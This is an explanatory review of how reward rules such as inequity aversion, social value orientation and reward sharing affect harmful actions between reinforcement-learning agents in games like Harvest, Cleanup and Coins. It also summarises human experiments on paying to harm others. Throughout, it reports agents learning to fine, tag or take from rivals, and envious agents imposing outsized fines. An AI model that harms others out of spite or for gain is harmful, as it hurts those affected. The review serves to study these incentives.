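# How inequity aversion, social value orientation and reward sharing change how much learning agents harm each other

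## How learning agents harm each other and how their rewards are changed

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. It gradually adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at the same time. Each typically treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because the others are learning too.

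Much of the research on conflict between learning agents uses small grid-like video games in which the agents collect apples or coins. Most of these games are sequential social dilemmas, in which play runs over many steps and each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced this class of games. An agent can harm a rival by knocking it out of play for a while, fining it, or taking something whose loss hurts the rival more than it helps the taker.

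Whether an agent learns to do these things depends on the reward it learns from. The environment gives an extrinsic reward, such as +1 for an apple. To change behaviour, researchers often change the reward an agent learns from and leave the game as it is. A reward transformation is a rule that turns the extrinsic rewards of all agents into the number that one agent learns from, called its subjective reward. The rule may subtract a penalty when agents' rewards are unequal (inequity aversion), aim for a set split between the agent and others (social value orientation), or add a share of the others' reward (reward mixing). These rules are usually meant to produce cooperation, but some also give an agent a reason to hurt another even when doing so brings it no extrinsic reward, as a game with only two moves can show.

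### From the given matrix to the effective matrix

The underlying idea predates this research. Interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978, separates the payoffs a situation offers people from the payoffs they act on. *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) describes a "given matrix" of each person's basic, nonsocial preferences, which the person converts into an "effective matrix" by taking the other's outcomes into account. It lists five conversions: raising the joint outcome, narrowing the difference between outcomes, raising the other's outcome, widening one's own lead, and lowering the other's outcome. The last two can make harm attractive, and so can narrowing the difference when the other person is ahead.

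In human examples, the given preferences may already include an impulse to harm. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999), in *Commitment, Pro-Relationship Behavior, and Trust in Close Relationships*, imagine that Mary is rude to John. His first impulse is to be rude back, and it takes a wider concern for the relationship to restrain him. By contrast, learning agents' given payoffs contain only apples, coins and fines, so another agent's loss has no value in itself until a transformation assigns it one. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, applied the two matrices to such agents, with extrinsic reward as the given payoffs.

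Suppose two agents have 5 points each, and each can hold, or fire a beam that takes 1 point from its user and 4 from its target. The table gives the extrinsic payoffs and then two possible subjective rewards for the row agent.

| Row's move, column's move | Given payoffs (row, column) | Row's reward if it learns from own minus other's | Row's reward if it learns from own plus other's |
|---|---|---|---|
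| Hold, hold | 5, 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Hold, fire | 1, 4 | −3 | 5 |
| Fire, hold | 4, 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Fire, fire | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the given payoffs, the row agent does best to hold, whether the column agent holds (5 against 4) or fires (1 against 0). If it learns from its lead, meaning its own payoff minus the column agent's, it does best to fire in both cases (3 against 0, or 0 against −3), even though firing still lowers its own payoff by 1. If both agents learn from their lead, both fire, and each gets 0 instead of the 5 it would get if both held. If the row agent learns from the sum of both payoffs, holding beats firing by 5 points instead of 1.

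The same calculation works for any fixed weight *w* on the other's reward, where *w* is the change in an agent's subjective reward when the other's reward rises by one. Firing changes the user's own reward by −1 and the target's by −4, so it changes the user's subjective reward by −1 − 4*w*, which is positive only if *w* is below −1/4. Many of the experiments use a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. The threshold is then −1/50, so a very small negative weight is enough to make firing worthwhile.

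The actual games have no payoff matrix. The transformation changes the rewards at every step, and in several of the rules the weight on another agent's reward changes sign depending on which agent has earned more.

### The games and their harmful actions

Five games recur in this literature, and papers often change the harmful action while keeping the name of the game.

Gathering is the simplest of these games. In Leibo and colleagues' version, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent has a time-out beam, which removes the other agent from the game for a set number of steps after two hits. Neither agent gains or loses reward at that moment, so the target loses only the apples it cannot collect while it is away.

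Harvest adds a resource that can collapse. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses an early form of it, in which an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. The chance per step is 0.01 with one or two neighbouring apples and 0.1 with more than four. With none it is zero, so an area that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. One hit from a time-out beam removes an agent for 25 steps. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces this with a fining beam. A hit takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, a miss takes nothing, and the target stays in play. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) still uses a time-out beam, with ten agents. Results from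 "Harvest" can therefore concern either of two quite different harms, temporary removal from play or a loss of reward.

HarvestPatch, McKee and colleagues' variant, groups the apples into separate patches, and a patch never regrows once its last apple is gone. Their agents have the fining beam. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses the same game with a beam that removes the target instead of fining it.

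In Cleanup, agents are tempted to leave work to others. Apples grow in a field only while a separate river stays clean enough. Waste keeps accumulating in the river, and an agent that goes to clean it gives up apples in the meantime. Hughes and colleagues again gave agents a fining beam that subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent firing it and 50 from the reward of the agent it hits. In the *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) version, a hit both fines the target 50 and removes it for 25 steps.

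*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses Coins, a game without a beam in which two players share a five-by-five board where coins of two colours appear. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

| Game and version | Harmful action | Direct effect on the harming agent | Effect on the target |
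|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering (Leibo and colleagues) | Time-out beam, two hits | 0 | Misses apples while away |
| Harvest (Perolat and colleagues; Demir and colleagues) | Time-out beam, one hit | 0 | Misses apples for 25 steps |
| Harvest (Hughes and colleagues) | Fining beam | −1 | −50 |
| HarvestPatch (McKee and colleagues) | Fining beam | −1 | −50 |
| Cleanup (Hughes and colleagues; McKee and colleagues) | Fining beam | −1 | −50 |
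| Coins (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | Taking the other's coin | +1 | −2 |

### When a selfish learner harms

In this literature, a selfish agent is one that learns only from its own extrinsic reward. It has reason to harm another agent when it gains more extrinsic reward from the harm, after discounting, than it loses in points and time. The size of the target's loss makes no difference to it.

In Coins, a selfish player has a simple reason to take the other's coin, because it gains 1 point and loses nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 sets of selfish players, which ended up collecting coins of every colour. Players that learned from the sum of both rewards took only coins of their own colour. When the trained policies played against copies of themselves, those trained on the summed reward averaged 68 points a game and the selfish ones averaged 2. The selfish score should be near zero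 if half of all coins go to the wrong player, because the average coin then adds 1 point to the pair's total and takes 1 away.

Firing the time-out beam loses an agent no points, but chasing and aiming take time. A hit lets the agent collect apples its rival would have taken, and this benefit should grow when apples are scarce or time-outs are long. Leibo and colleagues tested this in Gathering. They trained pairs of selfish agents for 40 million steps under different apple regrowth times and time-out lengths, and counted how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer and time-outs were longer. Since tagging itself earned nothing, the only reason to do it was competition for apples. The count includes misses, so it measures attempted harm rather than actual harm.

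Changes to the agents themselves had effects consistent with this. Agents that discounted the future less fired more, as expected for an action whose benefit comes only later: at a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth about 0.78 of an apple now, and at 0.9 only about 0.07. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents did not learn to fire, because removing the rival would not have let them eat any faster. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival, whereas collecting apples peacefully requires little attention to the other agent. So a low rate of harm can simply mean that the agent has not learned how to harm others.

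Perolat and colleagues followed larger groups of selfish agents through training and found three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, and the agents learned not to use the time-out beam because it brought them no benefit. Then they became so good at harvesting that the apples ran out about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half of what they had collected when moving at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to use the beam when apples were scarce, since removing a rival left more for themselves. They then gradually began using it when apples were more plentiful too.

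In this last phase, the harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level. With some agents always in time-out, fewer were eating at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back. Groups that could not tag at all depleted the apples much more. But not every time-out helped the group. Its total reward was highest when seven agents refrained from tagging, yet late in training an agent that tagged earned more than one that did not, however many others were tagging. The same incentive that led selfish agents to tag enough to help the group therefore gave them reason to continue until everyone was tagging.

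The fining beam offers no such return, because its user loses 1 point and the fined agent stays on the map and keeps eating. A selfish agent could recover the point only if the fine changed what the target did afterwards. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 selfish agents, playing in groups of five, on HarvestPatch and Cleanup. Early in training the agents fired so often that their returns were negative. They soon learned to stop, and returns rose, but they never learned to spare the apples reliably or to keep the river clean. By the end of training, agents in Cleanup rarely used the beam, and the group's total averaged −9.9 an episode. Each hit lowers that total by 51 points, so this would be about one hit every five episodes for a group that ate nothing, and somewhat more for a group that ate a few apples.

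These agents learned to stop from the 1-point penalty alone, because the 50 points came out of another agent's reward. McKee and colleagues made them selfish by setting their social value orientation to 0 degrees. An agent with that setting still loses some subjective reward when others earn, so these agents were not quite a clean baseline. However, their training curves closely resembled those from earlier studies of agents with unmodified rewards.

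The evidence supports the conclusion that selfish learners drop a harmful action that brings them nothing and keep one that increases their reward. In recent experiments by Demir and colleagues with unequally rewarded agents, learners whose rewards were not transformed still removed each other in Harvest and still took every coin in Coins. Comparing the two beams does not show that a small penalty is enough to deter selfish agents, because the beams differ in their effects as well as their penalties, and the experiments used different maps and learning algorithms. If removing another agent for 25 steps brings the agent that fires two extra apples, a penalty of 1 will not stop it. The combined beam in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* would be a better test, since it penalizes its user and also removes a competitor.

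### Measuring the harm

Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures for games of this kind, arguing that no single score describes a group whose members have partly opposed interests. Later papers use most of them, with small changes.

Collective return, or efficiency, is the total extrinsic reward of all agents in an episode; some papers divide it by the number of steps or agents. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. The Gini coefficient is the sum of the absolute differences in return over all ordered pairs of agents, divided by twice the number of agents times the group's total return. Equality is 1 when all agents have the same positive return, and 0.2 when one agent out of five gets everything. The formula is unreliable when fines push returns below zero. For example, two agents with returns of 10 and −8 have an equality of −3.5.

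Sustainability is the average time step at which agents receive positive rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, steady eating gives about 500, and a group that eats all the food early scores much lower. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out. A group of ten that never fires scores 10, and each 25-step time-out in a 1,000-step episode lowers the score by 0.025. The maximum depends on the size of the group, so raw peace scores can't be compared across groups of different sizes. Peace can be broken down by agent to show who spends time in time-out, but not who put them there. Demir and colleagues measure that by also counting how many other agents each agent zaps.

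Collective return cannot replace the other measures, and with time-out beams it can rise even as agents harm each other more. A time-out takes no points from anyone directly. In the last phase that Perolat and colleagues observed, the group's income rose while peace fell, so someone looking only at income would have concluded that the group was learning to manage its apples.

With fining beams, collective return does include the harm, but it combines fines with apples eaten. A group that eats 500 apples and fines nobody has the same return, 500, as a group that eats 1,010 apples and lands ten fines. Hughes and colleagues therefore report apples eaten alongside collective return in Harvest, and the gap between the two shows how much their envious agents lost to fines. Peace doesn't measure this harm, because a fined agent never leaves the game. Collective return also doesn't show how reward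 was distributed among agents. In HarvestPatch, McKee and colleagues found their highest collective returns in populations where a few agents took most of the reward.

Coins needs its own measure because a total reward of zero could mean either that nobody picked up a coin or that the players took a hundred coins, half of which belonged to the other player. Demir and colleagues use the share of collected coins that are the collector's own colour. Players that ignore colour score about one half, and players that never take the other's coins score 1.

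## Telling gratuitous harm, punishment and spite apart

Counts of fines and time-outs measure how much harm agents do, but the same hit can have different causes. In Harvest, for example, agent B might eat the last apples in an area, so that nothing will grow back there. If agent A then hits B with the fining beam, A loses 1 point and B loses 50.

Harm here means leaving another agent with less extrinsic reward than it would have had if the first agent had held back. B has already done harm by this definition, because its over-harvesting left the others with none of the later apples. B gained a few apples, so this is harm for gain, in which the harming agent ends up with more extrinsic reward and the other's loss is a side effect. A's fine would also be harm for gain if B backed away after a hit and left nearby apples to A. A would then have the same reason to fire at an agent that had not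 over-harvested.

Punishment is harm imposed in response to what the target did, whatever the motive. A's fine is punishment if A would not have fined B if B had left the last apples. It is deterrent punishment if A fines B because fines lead B, or agents that see the fine, to leave more apples later. It is retribution if A values B's loss for its own sake once B has over-harvested, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

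Harm is gratuitous if it brings the harming agent no extrinsic gain, now or later, and deters nothing. An agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it values another's loss for its own sake. Either can occur without the other. An agent that fires at random while still exploring does gratuitous harm without spite. A spiteful agent's fine is not gratuitous if it happens to teach the other agent to spare the apples.

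Changing the scene helps to separate the motives. For each motive, the table shows what A would do if it had only that motive and the motive outweighed the lost point. "Gain" assumes that B backs away when hit, and "closing a gap" gives A a reason to fine another agent only if that agent has earned more than A.

| Scene | Gain | Deterrence | Retribution | Closing a gap | Valuing any agent's loss |
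|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has over-harvested and is ahead of A | Fire | Fire | Fire | Fire | Fire |
| The same, on the last step of the game | Hold | Hold | Fire | Fire | Fire |
| The same, but no agent reacts to fines or learns from them | Hold | Hold | Fire | Fire | Fire |
| B is ahead but has not over-harvested | Fire | Hold | Hold | Fire | Fire |
| B has over-harvested, but A is ahead | Fire | Fire | Fire | Hold | Fire |

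No single change is enough to tell punishment, spite and gratuitous harm apart. If A fires on the last step, we can rule out gain and deterrence, but we still don't know whether A is responding to what B did, to B's lead, or to neither.

Harm on the last step of an episode is also hard to interpret when agents are still learning. B can learn from a fine at the end of one episode to harvest less in the next, but A normally gets no credit for that because its return covers only the current episode. The fine may therefore deter B even though deterrence gave A no reason to fire. A may also be unable to tell which step is the last. Freezing B's policy prevents further learning, but B may already have learned to flee when hit. A target that follows a fixed script would make a cleaner test, provided the onlookers cannot react either.

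### Two definitions of spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering caused by advanced AI, defines spite by motive in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. An agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". The report describes three kinds of spite. An agent with generalized spite values harming others as such, so A would fine B whatever B had done. A vengeful or retributive agent values harming those it perceives to have wronged it or broken a norm, so A would fine B only after the over-harvesting. An agent with group-specific spite values harming members of a particular group, such as all agents of one colour.

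The words "at least under some conditions" make this a broad definition. An agent that helps everyone except those who wrong it is still spiteful if it values the wrongdoers' losses as an end in themselves. Retribution is therefore a form of spite, but punishment used as a means to something else, such as deterrence, is not. The two are hard to tell apart in people. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a general wish to harm others rare and a wish to punish wrongdoers ubiquitous. It cites a review by Joshua Jackson and colleagues in which deterrence seems to explain little of how people take revenge. People mostly match the severity of a punishment to the offence, and they punish even partners they know they will never meet again.

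A single fine is weak evidence of what an agent values. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes the behavioural criterion that a system prefers an outcome if it chooses, across a wide range of contexts including ones outside its training, actions that it believes will make the outcome more likely. Firing in every row of the table would therefore be much better evidence of generalized spite than firing a thousand times in the first row.

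Biologists define spite by its effects, not its motive, so the term can apply even to bacteria. A spiteful behaviour lowers the fitness (roughly, the lifetime reproductive success) of both the actor and the recipient, according to the standard account reviewed in West and Gardner's *Altruism, Spite, and Greenbeards*. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that biologists have sometimes applied the term too freely. An animal that holds a larger territory than it needs harms the rivals it shuts out, but if it benefits from the reduced competition, the harm is selfish rather than spiteful.

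For learning agents, the closest counterpart to fitness is total extrinsic reward. Suppose an agent in Gathering has its lead over its rival as its subjective reward. It removes the rival with the time-out beam and eats three extra apples as a result. This agent is spiteful under the motive-based definition, because the rival's loss directly raises its subjective reward, but the act is selfish under the biologist's definition, because the agent gained apples. The exploring agent that fires the fining beam at random is spiteful under the biologist's definition, because both agents lose points, but not under the motive-based one, because it places no value on the other's loss.

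*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes evolutionary spite, which harms non-relatives and so benefits the actor's relatives, from psychological spite. It describes spiteful acts as rare in animals and surprisingly common in humans. They are rare in animals partly because biologists can seldom show that an apparently spiteful act will bring no benefit later. Calling a harm gratuitous requires the same proof, which is easier to get in a simulated game. Researchers can restart the game many times from the same moment, with and without the harmful act, and compare the agents' later rewards.

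### The sign of the weight on others' reward

Reward transformations allow a more direct test, because the formula shows what each agent learns to value. The test is whether the weight *w* on another agent's reward is ever negative and, if so, whether it is always negative or only in some states. This weight is now written as ∂*u*/∂*r*, where *u* is the agent's subjective reward and *r* is the other agent's extrinsic reward, with all other extrinsic rewards held fixed.

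A selfish agent gives another agent's reward a weight of 0, and an agent that learns from the sum of all rewards gives it a weight of 1. An agent that learns from its lead over one rival gives that rival's reward a weight of −1 in every state, which corresponds formally to generalized spite. Vengeful spite would require a weight that turns negative after the other agent does something wrong, and group-specific spite a weight that is negative only for certain agents. A penalty for earning less than others gives a negative weight only to agents that are ahead. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds, because the weight depends on how much the other agent has earned, not on what it did or which group it belongs to. The sign alone does not show whether such an agent values the other's loss for its own sake or only wants a smaller gap.

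A negative weight *w* on the other agent's reward is an incentive to harm, but a weight between −1/50 and 0 is too weak to make the fining beam worthwhile. More generally, if an action changes the agent's own reward by *g* and lowers the other's by *d*, the agent has an immediate incentive to take it when *g* is greater than *wd*.

The same inequality shows why a positive weight does not rule out harm. In Coins, taking the other player's coin gives the taker *g* = 1 and takes *d* = 2 from the other player. Counting only these immediate effects, an agent with a weight of 0.4 still gains 0.2 by taking the coin, and the gain disappears only when the weight reaches 1/2. An agent with a positive weight can also have reason to punish. Suppose five agents all learn from the group's total reward. A fine lowers that total by 51, but if it leads the target to spare enough trees for the group to eat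 60 more apples, the result is a net gain of 9. Discounting aside, an agent that values everyone's reward equally would then have reason to fine the target.

The test applies to the reward formula, not the trained policy. A policy repeats what training reinforced, so an agent may keep firing in a game where firing no longer brings any reward. McKee and colleagues' selfish agents fired often early in training, although their rewards gave them no incentive to. Conversely, an agent with a strongly negative weight may do no harm because it never learned to aim. Training might also produce spite that the formula does not contain, for example if developers keep only the agents that beat their rivals.

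Another, smaller mismatch is that the motive-based definition concerns other agents' preferences, whereas the weight concerns their extrinsic reward. The two usually agree, since an agent that loses 50 points normally loses subjective reward too.

### Experiments in which people pay to harm

Economists and psychologists have tested several of these variations on people playing for real money. A one-shot experiment has no later rounds, so punishing cannot improve how the target treats the punisher.

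In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) tested whether people would harm others who had done nothing wrong. They put 116 people, mostly students, into anonymous groups of four. Everyone earned money over ten rounds of betting, but two players in each group, chosen alphabetically, received larger stakes and then a gift. Players could then pay between 0.02 and 0.25 per unit to destroy, or "burn", the others' money. The lowest price matches the fining beam's ratio of 1 to 50.

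Burning other players' earnings could not make anyone money, yet 62.5% of the players did it, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. The amount burnt fell at the highest price, but the share of people who burnt did not depend on price. This is hard to reconcile with each person having their own fixed negative weight on others' earnings, because a higher price should then stop people whose weight is only slightly negative.

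Not all of this burning was spite towards innocent targets. Disadvantaged players burnt gift money much more than money won by betting, which suggests that they cared whether the others deserved their money, although this evidence is limited because the players with gifts were nearly always the richest too. Advantaged players showed the reverse pattern, and Zizzo and Oswald suggest that they expected the others to burn their money and retaliated in advance. *Fear the evil eye*, a working paper, describes a similar experiment in which only one randomly chosen player's decisions took effect, so nobody could lose money to a person whose money they had burnt. Almost half the players still burnt money, destroying about 23% of the others' earnings, so expected retaliation may explain some of the burning but not all of it.

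Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would pay to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model. They showed 491 people in the UK the results of earlier participants who had counted small pictures in a grid. These targets all had perfect scores and a £1.00 bonus, but they had used a language model's answers on anywhere from none to all of the five tasks. Each decider had 40 pence, could destroy 5 pence of a target's bonus for every penny spent, and gained nothing by it. The average share destroyed rose steadily with use of the model, reaching 36% for targets who had used it on every task. Because every target had the same bonus, unequal pay cannot explain that rise. Destroying the bonus also could not change work the target had already finished, so retribution for an undeserved reward fits best.

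The deciders also destroyed, on average, about 10% of the bonus of people who had no access to a model, although more than half of them took nothing from these targets. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing generalized spite, but envy could still play a part because the target's bonus was larger than the decider's 40 pence. With flat fees included, however, the decider had £2.65 and the target £2.00, so deciders were behind only if they compared bonuses rather than total pay.

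People also punish those who have helped them. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project, which paid each player 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. Players then saw what the others had given and could spend 1 token to deduct 3 from any of them. Punishment counts as antisocial when the target gave at least as much as the punisher.

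Antisocial punishment occurred in all 16 cities but varied widely, and in some places people punished generous players as harshly as free riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower average contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Adding the option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

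Antisocial punishment can have motives other than spite. Players who had lost more to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next, which suggests revenge. They did not know who had punished them, but generous players were the most likely suspects. Herrmann and colleagues also consider a desire to get ahead, since a player who spends 1 token to remove 3 from a target gains 2 relative to the target. Some players may also have hoped to make others contribute more.

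Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, tested whether people punish because they lost money or because they ended up with less than the person who took it. They recruited 560 people online and paired them. One player started with $0.70, and the partner could take $0.20 of it. The first player could then pay $0.10 to reduce the partner's money by $0.30. The loss was always the same, but the partner's starting sum varied, so a partner who took the money then had $0.30, $0.50 or $0.90, while the victim had $0.50. Taking money made punishment more likely only when it left the victim with less than the partner. However, the 280 potential punishers were spread over six conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the loss itself.

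In a larger follow-up, *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016) recruited 2,400 people and compared players in the United States and India. Among the Americans, 11% punished a thief who had not overtaken them and 27% punished one who had, but they very rarely punished a partner who took nothing. The Indian players punished thieves more often, at 19% and 50%, and they punished honest partners about as often as thieves who had not overtaken them. Nobody had punished these players before and there was no later round, so neither revenge nor deterrence can explain why they paid to harm an honest partner. Bone and colleagues suggest that they were competing for status.

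Other work suggests that punishment depends more on what a player did than on the resulting inequality. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, found that people did not reliably punish a player who created inequality without imposing a cost on anyone. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, had 320 people play a common-project game once and told them about the punishment stage only after they had contributed, so the threat of punishment could not influence contributions. People who showed a stronger dislike of inequality in a separate money-splitting task did not punish free riders more. A tax that narrowed the gaps between players also did not reduce total punishment.

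The tax did change who received punishment. When players started with very unequal sums, free riders with higher payoffs received more punishment without the tax, but not with it. Andersson and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests. Taken with the stealing games, it suggests that people respond both to what others did and to how much others have. A reward rule that compares only earnings can reproduce the response to how much others have, but it has no term for what they did.

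## Aversion to being behind others, and the punishment it produces

The best-known rule that compares only earnings comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), wanted one simple model to explain why people pay to punish free riders and yet behave selfishly in competitive markets. They assumed that some people dislike inequality in either direction, and that they dislike it more when they are the ones with less. With *n* players and payoffs *x*, the utility of player *i* is

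*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α/(*n* − 1) · Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) · Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other players *j*. The first adds up how far the richer players are ahead of *i*, and the second how far *i* is ahead of the poorer ones. Dividing by *n* − 1 keeps the strength of the effect from growing with group size. The parameter α sets the aversion to being behind (disadvantageous inequity aversion, or envy), and β sets the aversion to being ahead (advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt). Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. A player with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to shrink its lead by a dollar, which they find implausible. They see no reason for an upper limit on α.

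Fehr and Schmidt accept that people also care about intentions, but they left them out to keep the model easy to apply.

With two players, the formula gives a player who is behind the utility (1 + α)*x*ᵢ − α*x*ⱼ, and a player who is ahead (1 − β)*x*ᵢ + β*x*ⱼ. The weight on the other's payoff is therefore −α when behind and +β when ahead, so the same player has a reason to hurt a richer rival and a usually weaker reason to help a poorer one.

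### Comparing agents that are paid at different moments

The Fehr-Schmidt formula needs a single payoff for each player, but agents in Harvest eat their apples on different steps. If agent A eats on step 40 and agent B on step 43, a step-by-step comparison would put A ahead on one step and B ahead three steps later, although they have done equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards. The smoothed reward *e* of agent *j* at step *t* is

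*e*ⱼ(*t*) = γλ · *e*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *r*ⱼ(*t*)

where *r* is the extrinsic reward, γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that controls how fast past rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the smoothed reward at once, 0.9 on the next step and about 0.35 ten steps later. With *N* agents, the subjective reward of agent *i* is

*u*ᵢ(*t*) = *r*ᵢ(*t*) − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*e*ⱼ(*t*) − *e*ᵢ(*t*), 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*e*ᵢ(*t*) − *e*ⱼ(*t*), 0)

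Each agent also observes everyone's smoothed reward on every step. (The equation in Hughes and colleagues' paper has a misprint in the β term. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, give the correct form.)

In this version, an agent receives its own reward once but is penalized for a gap on every step until the gap fades, so a given α has more force than in the original formula. With γ at 0.99 and γλ at 0.9, an apple eaten by a richer rival in a two-player game lowers the agent's discounted return by about 9α, as long as the agent stays behind. The comparison also covers only recent reward, so an agent that ate a hundred apples early in the episode may count as behind later. It excludes future reward too. Mohamed and colleagues point out that an agent that has just cleaned the river in Cleanup looks worse off than the others, even though apples will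 soon grow for it.

### When a fine pays

Suppose an agent that is behind pays a cost *c* to take *d* from the only other agent, and the target is still ahead afterwards. The fine lowers the agent's utility by (1 + α)*c* and raises it by α*d*, so it pays when

*d*/*c* > (1 + α)/α

Fehr and Schmidt give the same threshold in dollars. A player with an α of 4 will give up one dollar if this takes more than 1.25 dollars from a richer opponent, and a player with an α of 1 will do so if it takes more than 2 dollars. The threshold stays above one dollar however large α is, so a player with this kind of envy never pays more than the target loses, because that would leave the player further behind.

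The fining beam has a ratio of 50 to 1, so any α above 1/49, or about 0.02, is enough. (This is slightly above the 1/50 that applied to a fixed weight, because the point the agent pays also widens the gap.)

A fine of 50 will often put the target behind the agent that fined it, since an apple is worth only 1. The table treats the decision as a single step in which the first agent has 0 points and its target has 3. It shows the first agent's utility after no fine, one fine and two fines, for two levels of guilt. For comparison, it also shows the reward of an agent that learns from its lead alone.

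| Fines | Points (agent, target) | α = 5, β = 0.05 | α = 5, β = 0.4 | Own minus target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 3 | −15 | −15 | −3 |
| One | −1, −47 | −3.3 | −19.4 | 46 |
| Two | −2, −97 | −6.75 | −40 | 95 |

With β at 0.05, from the set of values that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the agent benefits from imposing the first fine. It removes an envy penalty of 15, but loses 1 point and adds a guilt penalty of 2.3 for leaving the target 46 points behind. With β above about 0.30, the guilt and the lost point together outweigh the envy removed, so the agent does better not to fine.

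More generally, when the target leads by *D* points and *D* is below 49, fining raises the punisher's utility if α*D* is greater than 1 + β(49 − *D*). At an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, that holds for any lead above about 0.7, so a lead of one apple is enough to justify a 50-point fine. Fehr and Schmidt's punishers are more restrained because they can choose the size of the punishment, whereas the beam's fine is fixed. In the equilibrium Fehr and Schmidt describe, punishers take just enough to bring a free rider down to their own level.

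The second fine leaves the agent worse off at either level of guilt. Once the target is behind, the weight on its reward is +β, so hurting it further only adds to the agent's guilt. Even an agent with no guilt would lose a point and gain nothing. The agent that learns from its lead has a weight of −1 in every state, so it gains another 49 from each fine and has no reason to stop. A negative β would have a similar effect, since the agent would then enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but leave them out of the model. With smoothed rewards, the agent stops fining only temporarily, because the fine fades from the target's record along with its apples, and the agent can have a reason to fire again when the target next pulls ahead.

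Bystanders make punishment less attractive. Fining another agent lowers the punisher's own reward, which puts it further behind any bystander who is level with it or ahead. If all the others are level or ahead, and the target stays ahead after the fine, the threshold ratio becomes (*n* − 1)(1 + α)/α. This matches Fehr and Schmidt's condition for a single envious player to make a credible threat against free riders. With five agents and the fining beam, α then has to be above about 0.09 instead of 0.02. An agent with an α of 5 needs a ratio of only 4.8, far below the beam's 50. Several punishers acting together need a lower ratio, because they do not fall behind one another.

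### Harvest: one envious agent is enough

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on their versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and compared envy and guilt separately with selfish learners. In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt. It raised collective return, the number of apples eaten and sustainability well above the levels of the selfish groups, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others when they over-harvested.

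Their explanation is based on timing. An agent that strips an area reduces the group's later harvest, but learning algorithms are poor at connecting an action with a consequence hundreds of steps later. Its smoothed reward, however, rises as soon as it eats. This puts it ahead and gives the envious agent a reason to fire, so the over-eater loses 50 points at about the time it took the apples. The fine replaces a long-term loss that the agent would struggle to learn about with an immediate one.

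To test this, they delayed the envy penalty. Effective policing then failed to develop, and they conclude that the penalty has to coincide with the over-eating. The result fits their explanation but doesn't rule out another. A delay also postpones the relief that the envious agent gets from a successful hit, which should make firing harder to learn. Policing could therefore have failed because punishment was badly timed or because it was less frequent.

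Hughes and colleagues call this cooperation "grossly inefficient" because the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. An envious agent doesn't weigh that loss against the apples a fine might save. Its subjective reward depends on how far it is behind the others, so it has the same reason to fine an agent that will never learn from the fine as one that will.

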